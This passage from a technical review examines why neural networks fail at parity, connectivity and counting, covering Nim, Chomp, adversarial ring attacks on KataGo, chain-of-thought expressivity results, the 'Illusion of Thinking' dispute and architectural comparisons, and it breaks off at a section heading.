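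Search did not reliably correct these errors. In the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The policy output assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. The search ran more than four million simulations, but only about nine of them (0.00021%) tried the winning move. In a position with six heaps, where the policy output assigned a lower probability to its wrong choice, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

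The network was recurrent, and in principle such a network can solve the task by keeping the parity of each column in its state as it reads the heaps. Limited expressivity therefore probably doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps. Two further experiments suggest that the problem lies in learning, although neither is conclusive. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. On five heaps, the table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the network, but the table for predicting the winner was no better.

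Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then always to take a single counter, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training procedure works, but the new game is so much easier that parity may not be the only reason for the difference. They acknowledge that they did not test a wide range of architectures and settings.

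*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024), a later paper by one of the two, argues for an architectural explanation. It proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision are no more powerful than fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. But the theorem applies to Nim with unlimited heaps, so it does not explain why the program failed on the seven-heap game, which has at most 49 counters.

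Riis also trained networks on a million examples with correct answers, using 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network that received only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, close to chance, while one that also received the previous position became almost perfect. The first network failed even with correct answers to learn from, so the misleading results of self-play cannot be the only cause of its failure.

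The second network did not need to solve the parity problem. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, where every column is even, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 4. This changes the 2s and 1s columns. The player only has to find a move that changes the same two columns, such as removing the heap of 3, and can ignore the other heaps. This method is also a shortcut, because it requires that the columns were even before the opponent's move. It works throughout a game as long as the player has made no mistake, but fails on positions from other games.

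*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested both explanations on the game of Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, the first player has a simple winning strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such general strategy is known for other rectangles.

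In sample games on square boards, the standard program found a winning move whenever there was one. It did much worse on 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards. Kong and colleagues then tried showing it previous positions, as Riis had done, and separately added a training signal based on the best moves from an exact solver. The table shows how often each version chose a best move, over 60 games per board.

| Version | 9 × 10 board | 10 × 11 board |
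|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| With previous positions | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| With the solver's moves in training | 94.8% | 100% |

Previous positions did not help, perhaps because a single move in Chomp does not reveal the right reply as it does in Nim. The solver's moves helped a great deal, with no change to the search. This suggests that the network could play far better and that self-play had failed to supply the right signal. But even on the larger board, the result was perfect only for complete games from the start. On 35 positions that Kong and colleagues reached through random moves, the same version chose a best move 83% of the time. In Connect Four, the solver's moves raised the rate only from 78.5% to 84.9%, and none of the 60 games was free of mistakes.

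### Where the two views make different predictions

If the network fails because training stops at a shortcut, better examples should remove the failure without any change to the network, whereas a failure caused by the architecture should persist whatever the examples. The experiments on connectivity, search and Chomp all support the shortcut explanation for inputs that the network has enough layers to handle. For longer inputs, the proofs still apply, so no choice of examples will help.

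The views also differ on which inputs should be hard. On the architectural view, difficulty should increase with the distance information has to travel. Breaking a ring of 36 stones at one link increases the greatest distance between two stones from 18 links to 35, so the broken ring should be at least as hard to judge as the intact one. But KataGo does much better on broken rings, as one would expect if it had learned a method for trees. The failures on cliques contradict the distance explanation even more clearly.

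Adding layers without changing the training examples should help if the network is too shallow, but do little if it has learned a shortcut. The evidence is mixed. Extra layers did not help in Ye and colleagues' connectivity experiments, but they clearly helped the small transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained to follow chains of references. That task may have had fewer shortcuts.

The two explanations can also work together. According to Ye and colleagues, training on examples that a network cannot handle rewards the shortcut, which then causes errors on graphs that the network could have handled. A limit on depth can therefore cause errors even on graphs well within that limit. Wu's account also combines the two explanations, since convolution makes it natural to pass totals from stone to stone, and rings are so rare that training hardly ever penalizes the result.

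The shortcut view predicts that training KataGo on more rings should help, but not how far the improvement will extend. If the network learns a general method for rings, it should also evaluate unfamiliar ones correctly. If it only adds special cases to its old method, an attacker should be able to find rings it still gets wrong.

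## The view that the gaps close once models compute in steps

The limits on depth and the learned shortcuts both concern a single forward pass, but a language model rarely has to answer in one. If a model with 30 layers writes 1,000 tokens first, its answer can depend on up to 30,000 layers of computation in sequence. Similarly, hardly anyone can tell at a glance whether a page of 1,000 binary digits has an even number of ones, but anyone patient enough can work it out with a pencil. Supporters of the third view think most blind spots are limits on what a model can do in a single pass, and they expect these failures to go away once a model can write intermediate steps, run a program or search.

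### Parity with a written running state

A model can read the string 1011010011 from left to right and, after each bit, write 1 if the number of ones so far is odd or 0 if it is even.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Written state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last state is 0, so the number of ones is even (there are six). Each state depends only on the previous state and the next bit, so the model has four cases to learn, whereas an answer given in one pass depends on all ten bits at once.

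At each step, attention still has to find the right bit, and Hahn's argument about dilution also applies to this lookup. But the lookup is much easier than the hand-built constructions for parity in one pass. To put 90% of its weight on one token among 1,000, a head must score that token 9.1 higher than every other. Among a million tokens, the gap has to be 16.

Written steps have two drawbacks. First, the result of a pass's last layer can reach the first layer of a later pass only through the token the model writes, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, a token carries at most about 16 bits. That is enough for parity, which needs one bit, but a graph search has to record which points it has already reached, and that takes many tokens. Second, a longer chain is more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 10 steps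 is free of errors 99% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

### How much a longer chain adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a fixed-depth transformer can compute when it may write a given number of tokens before answering. Feng and colleagues had already shown that transformers can solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, if they use a chain of thought, and probably cannot otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal's results cover whole classes of problems. In the table, n is the length of the input.

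| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most the problems in TC0 | parity |
| About log n | at most the problems in L | none known that these steps make solvable |
| About n | at least every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input | the order of five objects after n rearrangements |
| About n² | at least everything a Turing machine does in n² steps | whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
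| Any fixed power of n | exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n | whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction |

A logarithmic number of steps therefore adds little, if anything. It might be enough for connectivity in graphs with two-way links, a problem in L, but nobody has shown this. It is not enough for graphs with one-way links unless a widely held conjecture is false. The last row includes problems that a network whose depth grows only logarithmically probably still can't solve.

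In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To compute the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current place on the tape, then looks up the most recent token that records a symbol written there.

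Attention produces averages instead of sums, so place 3 appears as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by using layer normalisation to remove the changing denominator. From the place x and the number of tokens i, the network forms the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scales it to length one. Place 3 then becomes (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22) for every i. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the products gives exactly 1 if the places are the same and less if they differ. For places 3 and 4 the result is 0.997, but for places 300 and 301 it differs from 1 by less than a ten-billionth, so longer computations need more digits of precision, as with the parity constructions. The proof sets the weights by hand, so it is about expressivity and does not show whether training would find them.

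No chain length is enough to solve every problem. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that, from linear length upwards, slightly longer chains always solve some problems that shorter ones cannot. For example, n^1.01 steps can do more than n. Known comparisons with Turing machines give only a coarser result, that t⁹ steps can do more than t. To refine it, Le and colleagues suppose, for contradiction, that a small increase adds nothing, and then pad a problem's input with blank symbols. Because the padded input is longer, the same number of steps counts as a shorter chain relative to it. They use this to show that the next small increase would add nothing either. Repeating the argument up to t⁹ contradicts the coarser result.

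Real models also have a limited context length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a maximum. The construction for one-way links would need on the order of a million steps for a graph that takes 1,000 tokens to describe. This is an upper bound, so a shorter procedure may exist, but the theorems do not guarantee that the necessary steps will fit.

### Pause tokens

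Chain of thought is slow because each token has to wait for the one before it. Pause tokens are a faster alternative. They are blank tokens, such as a row of dots, placed after the input, and the network processes them all at the same time. They give the network more positions to compute in, but no more layers.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade prove that transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if they have enough pause tokens and their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. These transformers can therefore compute parity, but they can't decide connectivity if, as conjectured, it lies outside TC0. Chain of thought is probably much more powerful. London and Kanade cite a proof by Li and colleagues that two-layer transformers with chain of thought can compute anything that circuits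 of reasonable size can, as long as the weights may differ for each input length.

London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits, with as many pause tokens as bits. When trained only on the correct final answer, no version of the network beat chance at any length. They therefore added an intermediate target for each pause token. The j-th target was whether the string contained at least j ones. For the string above, which has six ones, the ten targets are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. These are the outputs of the first layer in the threshold circuit for parity, with one token for each gate.

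In a version without pause tokens, each token could use only the tokens before it, so it could not compare the whole string with a threshold. The network's targets were instead the running parities, the same states as in the table above. Its accuracy fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. A chain of thought would contain the same states, but this network had to produce them all in one pass and could not read any back. The comparison suggests that training on the right intermediate results helps little unless the network can use them in later steps.

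Part of the benefit of pause tokens comes from their access to the whole string. When London and Kanade let every token use the entire input, the network was almost perfect up to 200 bits even without pause tokens, though the version with pause tokens did better. They think pause tokens have limited practical value, because a task may need far more of them than it has input tokens and the network has to be trained to use them.

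### Handing the algorithm to a program

Most current language models can also call tools. The model writes a short program, other software runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads next. The programs for counting and connectivity at the start of this report are as short for ten million items as for ten. The network only has to recognise the task, write a program that appears in many textbooks and pass it the right input. An ordinary processor, which almost never makes an error, then carries out the thousands of sequential steps, so the network does not have to contain or execute the algorithm itself.

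Go programs get their extra steps from search, but they cannot write a loop that traces a ring of stones. The case for this view therefore depends on language models.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known challenge to this view, from researchers at Apple, concerns carrying out long procedures without tools. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

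Models that write a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, did better than their ordinary versions on puzzles of medium size. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the thinking models began to write less, although they were far below their length limits. Putting the solution algorithm into the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general methods for solving problems.

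Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen argued that Tower of Hanoi solutions for many disks are too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 disks, and some models broke off with a note that the answer would otherwise be too long. The paper also objected that the test had marked models wrong on versions of River Crossing that have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people share a small boat, and it cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out the 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

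In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models made their first mistakes long before they could have run out of space.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens at 10 per move | Typical place of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | within about the first 100 moves |
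| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | before move 50 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

This convincingly answers the objection about length. The models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, which would fit the shortcut view better than it would fit a general inability to reason.

They reply to the point about tools that a program would reveal nothing about reasoning, just as a student who uses software in an integration exam hasn't shown that they understand integration. That is fair if the aim is to study the chain of thought itself, but Lawsen's test is more informative for someone who wants to know whether a system will fail in use. The test also suggests that the models knew the algorithm but made mistakes executing it, which would explain why putting the algorithm in the prompt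 did not help.

The errors on 12 disks are still puzzling. The first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are exactly the 10-disk solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get through more than 100 of those moves when the puzzle had 10 disks. The moves are the same, so a constant rate of random slips cannot explain why it failed earlier in the sequence with 12.

### Reruns with newer models and shorter tasks

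Asking for shorter outputs did not prevent failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. The hardest solvable cases had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

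Other researchers attribute the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small random errors that accumulate over many moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test with ten disks, labelled in random order so that models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of requested moves grew, in the way this explanation predicts. If it is right, checking each step should prevent the collapse, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that it does. A system called MAKER split the 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 moves, asked a model for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. It completed the puzzle without a mistake. Without voting, even an accuracy of 99.999% per move would give a perfect solution only about once in 36,000 attempts.

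Voting works only if the errors are random. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where they are not. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the best strategy, allowed no tools and set reasoning to low for o4-mini and GPT-5.2. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few positions these two models were wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote selected the wrong answer.

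The models usually picked the right move on these positions but then wrote down the new board incorrectly. In a long run of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave out a red one and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Breaking the task into steps had reduced it to copying a row of symbols, but copying that row correctly requires counting, so the blind spot remained within a single step.

Pushkin and Abbé reduced these errors by having the model predict eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and comparing the results. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, while isolated steps failed with more than 11 of each. They also suggest numbering the checkers so that no two symbols in a run are the same, but have not tested this. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi are already numbered, which may be why voting works so well there.

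Newer models solve harder versions of most of these puzzles, but the gains are uneven. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed it, although it was the best of the six at logic puzzles, which it solved up to the sixth level. All six failed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. These results are weaker evidence than the others because the levels are only roughly comparable between puzzles. None of these reruns is more recent than April 2026, so they do not show where the limit lies for the best models of late 2026.

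### What has to happen before the first step

Computing in steps helps only if the model does it. A model that answers a counting question immediately is limited to what it can compute in one pass, even if it could have written a perfect program. More reasoning does not always lead to the right decision. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with its thinking mode on tried to do a calculation entirely in its chain of thought, never called the code tool, and gave a confident wrong answer. With thinking off, the same model used the tool correctly.

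Such decisions are easy when the question is "How many ones are in this string?" but harder when the count or connection is a small part of a larger task and the wording gives no sign of it. A model that relies on a shortcut may also assign its quick answer such a high probability that it doesn't check it, much as KataGo rated its chance of winning above 99% while its ring of stones was already in danger.

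The model also has to take in the input correctly before it writes anything. A graph search gives the wrong answer if the model leaves out a link when it copies the graph into the program, and the checkers show that copying can fail even on a short row of symbols. If the input is text in a file, the program can simply read the file directly. Images are harder. If the network's first pass over a drawing represents a ring with a small gap as closed, every later step starts from the wrong figure, and even a flawless search will report a loop that is not there. To catch the error, the model would have to process the image again, for instance by running a program on the pixels, and it would need some reason to do so.

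## Does a different architecture remove the failures?

If a network's design causes a blind spot, networks of another design should be free of it, even after the same training. Some weaknesses in Go do depend on the design. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of networks trained outside the main run, includes a very small one with six blocks of layers. In normal games it may match or beat many of KataGo's older ten-block networks. But the page warns that six blocks are too few to take in the whole board at once, so the network may be unusually weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races. This is the kind of weakness we would expect if design were the cause, and the obvious remedy is to add layers.

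Wu told Go Magic that adding whole-board information made KataGo much stronger, but it did not remove the failure on rings, since the networks that lost to the cyclic attack already had it. They got that information through global pooling, which provides only a summary of the board. A better test would be a network that can use detailed information from the whole board when processing each part of it.

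### A Go program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, built such a program. They kept KataGo's inputs, its output layers and most of its self-play method, but replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and treats each square as a token. Each token covers a two-by-two block of points, so the board becomes 100 tokens. The final network had 16 layers and an embedding dimension of 384. Tracing a ring of 36 stones by doubling takes five rounds, so 16 layers is not obviously too few.

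The program is strong but needs a lot of search. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it matches the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits per move, judging by its games against KataGo. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points and lost its first game to Ryan Li after falling behind in a complicated opening pattern, the flying dagger. Li agreed to avoid this pattern in the rematch and lost by four points.

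The flying dagger is a known weakness of Go programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with it by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer program's training did not include. One game is little evidence, but it suggests that a program with a different architecture can have the same weakness if it isn't trained on such examples.

The program was also weak against rings. Wang and colleagues' adversary had trained only against convolutional networks, yet it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. This rate is low, but the adversary loses to human beginners, so skill at Go does not explain its wins. Its wins in the sample games were by 86 points or more.

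Tseng and colleagues continued the adversary's training against the transformer. The new version won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against no more than 2,048. Its extra training took 409 days of computing on a V100 chip, about 73% of the 563 days used to train the transformer itself. The original attack on KataGo needed only 14% of its target's training computation. But KataGo's training had used about 28 times as much computation as the transformer's, so an attack of the same size would be a much smaller share of it. The difference in percentages therefore does not show that transformers are harder to attack.

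The new adversary tends to fill the board and to put small groups inside the ring. In one game on the *Vision transformer* page, it had formed its inner group by move 49, and the program completed a ring around it at move 248. The program captured the inner group a few moves later, but the adversary played back into the space and built another one, and by move 283 the program had lost the ring. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits, using a square inner group and making sure the surrounding white groups had plenty of liberties.

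These results show that the weakness can occur without convolution. Wu's account, in which the network passes liberty totals from stone to stone, could also apply to transformers. A transformer can learn that method by giving most of its attention to neighbouring points.

Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. They name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only faces an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

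### Mixing convolution and attention

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) obtained a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks that have one token for every point on the board. They compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks.

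Both networks learned from the same one million games between strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of design better than comparing KataGo with the vision transformer, which also differed in training data, amount of training and playing strength.

| Test | Convolution only | Convolution and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging who ends up owning the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
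| Games in which the cyclic attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The first row uses 24 games that Wang and colleagues published. For each point, the network predicts the final owner on a scale from −1 (White) to 1 (Black), and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. A confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4. A network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1, so even the mixed network did no better on average than that. The mixed network's average may combine rings that it predicted accurately with others that it got confidently wrong.

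For the second row, Ju and colleagues took one position from each of the same 24 games, with a ring already on the board, and played it 30 times against Wang and colleagues' adversary. Their margin of error of about three percentage points treats all 720 games as independent, but games from the same starting position probably tend to end alike. If the position completely determined the result, there would be only 24 independent results, and the margin would be 17 or 18 points. Even then, a drop of 46 points would be too large to dismiss.

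More importantly, the adversary had never trained against either network. Before its extra training, it won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer. Afterwards it won 78%, even with the transformer searching much more deeply. The 23.91% therefore measures resistance to one existing attack, and nobody knows how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

The convolutional network had learned entirely from human games, yet the attack succeeded against it 70% of the time, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness either. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, and that rarity is a more likely common cause.

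### Ladders are common, and still hard

A ladder is a sequence in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. The attacker leaves the group with a single liberty, so it faces capture on the next move. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The stones form a staircase that continues until it reaches the edge, where the group runs out of liberties and dies. If the staircase first meets a friendly stone, the group usually escapes, so a stone in the far corner can decide the outcome from the start.

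A person or a short program can follow a ladder easily because each player has only one sensible move at each step. KataGo's inputs include information about possible ladders, so its network does not have to compute them unaided.

Ju and colleagues took 1,655,000 ladders from the Tygem games and tested the networks on a separate set of 166,500. They froze each trained network and trained a small added output to predict whether the group would escape. If this output predicts well, the information must already be in the network. Half of the groups escaped, but guessing would score below 50% because the researchers counted any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong.

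Unlike large rings, ladders are common in the collection, with more than one per game on average, so rarity can hardly explain the convolutional network's poor score on them. Attention improved the score, which suggests that the convolutional design was a handicap, as one would expect when a ladder's outcome depends on a distant stone.

Even this evidence leaves some doubt, because the games may seldom show how a ladder turns out. Strong players work out a ladder before they start it and rarely play a hopeless one to the end. The test also measures what a network happened to learn while predicting moves and winners. A convolutional network trained specifically on ladders might do much better.

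The effect of attention depended on where it was placed in the network. In tests on nine-by-nine boards, where the networks did learn by self-play, Ju and colleagues gave each program two seconds per move against four KataGo networks. A network of six convolutional blocks won 54.6% of its games, and one of six transformer blocks won 39.9%. The best mixture, with a transformer block after every two convolutional ones, won 60.8%. A network with a transformer block first, four convolutional blocks in the middle and another transformer block last won 43.9%. The pure transformer did worse partly because it took more than twice as long to evaluate a position, so it could search less.

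### KataGo's own transformers

Tseng and colleagues had also found convolution better suited to Go. A convolutional network trained the same way learned faster than their smallest transformer and ended up about as strong as a transformer with five times as many weights. Two years later, KataGo's transformers overtook its convolutional networks. In early July 2026, the strongest rated network on KataGo's training site was still convolutional, but in August, AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reported that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer. It described the analysis as significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

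The company is advertising an upgrade, so its claims may be biased, and fewer misreadings in ordinary fights would be weak evidence about how the networks handle rings. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a cyclic attack. Even a good result would be hard to interpret because KataGo's training now includes ring positions, so an improvement could come from the architecture, those examples or both.

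### Tracing a path through an image

Outside Go, the best-known test of connectivity is Pathfinder, which Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Long-Range Spatial Dependencies with Horizontal Gated Recurrent Units*. Each image contains several winding dashed lines and two dots, and the task is to determine whether one line joins the dots. A single recurrent layer, which repeatedly updates every point of the image using the points around it, matched or beat much larger convolutional networks. Repeated local updates suit the task because they can follow a line step by step.

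Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) made the task harder in *Long Range Arena*, a set of tests for long inputs, by feeding the network each image one pixel at a time, row by row. In the larger version, Path-X, an image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a sequence of 16,384. Two pixels that touch vertically are 128 places apart, and nothing in the input marks them as neighbours. The standard transformer scored about 71% on the smaller version, but every model they tested stayed at chance (50%) on Path-X.

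State-space models were the first to succeed on Path-X. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model reads a sequence while updating a list of numbers, but the update is simple enough to compute for all positions in parallel. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, a model whose starting weights preserve information over long distances. S4 reached 88% on Path-X, and a revised version reached 96%. Transformers had reached only 50%, so this looked like strong evidence that the architecture mattered.

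Amos, Berant and Gupta (2024) showed in *Never Train from Scratch* that most of the difference between the transformer and S4 came from training. They first trained a transformer to predict missing pixels in the task's own images, then trained it on the answers in the usual way. Its accuracy on Path-X rose from chance to about 88%, with no additional images. S4's lead shrank from nearly fifty points to a few.

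The original transformer had therefore failed to learn something it could compute. A likely reason is that each image of 16,384 pixels comes with only one bit of information about whether the dots are connected, and a network that has not yet learned which pixels are neighbours cannot make much use of it. Predicting missing pixels provides many more training signals per image and rewards the network for learning how a dashed line continues. S4's starting weights seem to provide some of the same help before training.

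This makes it hard to interpret a difference in performance between architectures when every network starts from random weights. One design may do better because it can compute more, or because its starting point happens to suit the task. In the second case, better training may remove the difference.

### Recurrent networks and the sign of a number

Traditional recurrent networks, an older design, do best at counting. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained several kinds of network to count and then tested them on longer sequences than any in training. The traditional recurrent networks still counted correctly with little difficulty. Transformers needed the right kind of position information to succeed. Newer recurrent designs, including state-space models, did much worse than the traditional ones.

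Chang and Bisk attribute the last result to the changes that let the newer designs train in parallel. Parity offers a simple example of what such changes can cost. In its simplest form, the newer kind of update is

s(t) = a · s(t−1) + b

where s is the state, and a and b depend only on the current input. A computer can combine many such updates in advance, because two in a row amount to another update of the same form. Traditional recurrent networks apply a more complicated function at each step, so they have to wait for the previous state.

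Parity is easy for this update if a can be negative. Start with s = 1, keep b at 0, and use a = −1 for every one and a = 1 for every zero. For the string 1011010011 from the previous section, the states are

−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1

The final 1 means the number of ones is even. The same two rules work for strings of any length, and the state never needs more than one bit.

Many state-space models, however, restrict a to values between 0 and 1 to keep the state stable. Suppose such a model reads a long run of ones. If a is less than 1, the state moves towards a fixed value, b/(1 − a), and always approaches it from the same side:

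s(t) − b/(1 − a) = aᵗ · (s(0) − b/(1 − a))

The correct answer keeps alternating, but the state changes less and less until the computer stores consecutive states as the same value. If a equals 1, the state can count the ones, but a later layer must then compute whether a large count is odd or even, which is the original problem.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this limit in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. They also modified existing designs, including the state-space model Mamba, to allow a negative multiplier, and the modified networks learned parity. In this case the architecture was plainly the obstacle, and a very small change was enough to fix it.

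The change does not help with everything. Tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements requires the entries of the state to mix, and a separate multiplier for each entry cannot mix them. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that common state-space models are limited to TC0, as fixed-depth transformers are, so these models probably cannot track the order at every length, even though they are recurrent in form.

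Hybrid language models contain both attention layers and recurrent layers. In principle, a recurrent layer with negative multipliers can track parity over any distance, and an attention layer can look up a particular earlier token without storing the whole text in a small state. But a hybrid can track parity this way only if its recurrent layers permit the necessary update and training finds it.

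### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers keep the same kind of layer but vary the number of steps. They feed the output of a block of layers back into the same block as many times as the input requires. This suits connectivity because Merrill and Sabharwal's matrix-squaring construction needs only logarithmic depth and can use the same two layers for every squaring. Longer paths then require more passes but no new weights.

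Looping also helps with learning. In an ordinary network, each layer has to learn its own part of a repeated procedure, and the later layers may get little training if most examples are short. In a looped network, every example trains the same step. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2025) trained looped networks on parity and several arithmetic tasks, with more passes for longer inputs. The networks still worked on inputs much longer than those they had trained on, where ordinary transformers failed. For parity, the number of passes grew in proportion to the length of the string, so this solution is slower than a single forward pass, as a chain of thought is.

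A looped network repeats whatever step it has learned, even a wrong one. If a looped Go network learned to pass liberty totals from stone to stone, further passes would increase its error on rings. After 100 passes, it would count 201 liberties for a ring that has 12. It would judge rings better only if training led it to learn a step that also works on them.

### An experiment to separate design from training

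The clearest architectural failure is parity in state-space models with non-negative multipliers, because a proof shows that no such model can solve it for all input lengths, and a small design change makes a solution possible. The six-block Go network's failure is probably architectural too. The transformer's failure on Path-X was mostly due to training. The failure on ladders falls somewhere between the two, since attention helped a great deal but nobody has trained a convolutional network directly on ladders.

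It is harder to tell whether a different architecture removes the failure on rings. Convolutional networks, a pure transformer and a network trained only on human games all misjudge them. Ju and colleagues found that attention may still reduce the weakness, but their test cannot distinguish a network that judges rings correctly from one whose errors the old adversary was not trained to exploit.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the design and the training data independently. Researchers would assemble two sets of games, one without any large rings and one with many. They would train a convolutional network, a transformer, a mixture of the two and a looped network separately on each set. They would then train a new attacker against each of the eight networks, using the same amount of computation for each. The networks would need to be about equally strong in ordinary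 play, since a weaker program may lose for reasons unrelated to rings.

If the design is the main cause, some designs should resist the attack even without rings in training, and others should fail even with them. If the rarity of rings is the main cause, all four designs should fail without rings in training and improve with them. The design could also affect how much a network learns from a given number of examples. To test this, the training could include only rings of up to 20 stones, and the attacker could try to build larger ones. A network that has learned a general procedure should handle those too.

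Anyone could already run a much easier test, which is to break rings as Wang and colleagues did and compare how much the evaluations change in KataGo's last convolutional networks and in its first transformers. This would show whether the transformers still treat a closed ring differently from a broken one when the difference should not matter. It would not show whether architecture caused the original weakness, because both kinds of network have had ring positions in their training data.

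## Does training on the failures remove them?

If KataGo misjudges rings because they rarely appear in its training, adding more should help. Self-play games don't have to start from an empty board, so this is easy to arrange. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games already started from custom positions that rarely arise on their own, such as the flying dagger. In December 2022, Wu began adding positions with rings.

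### Ring positions in KataGo's self-play

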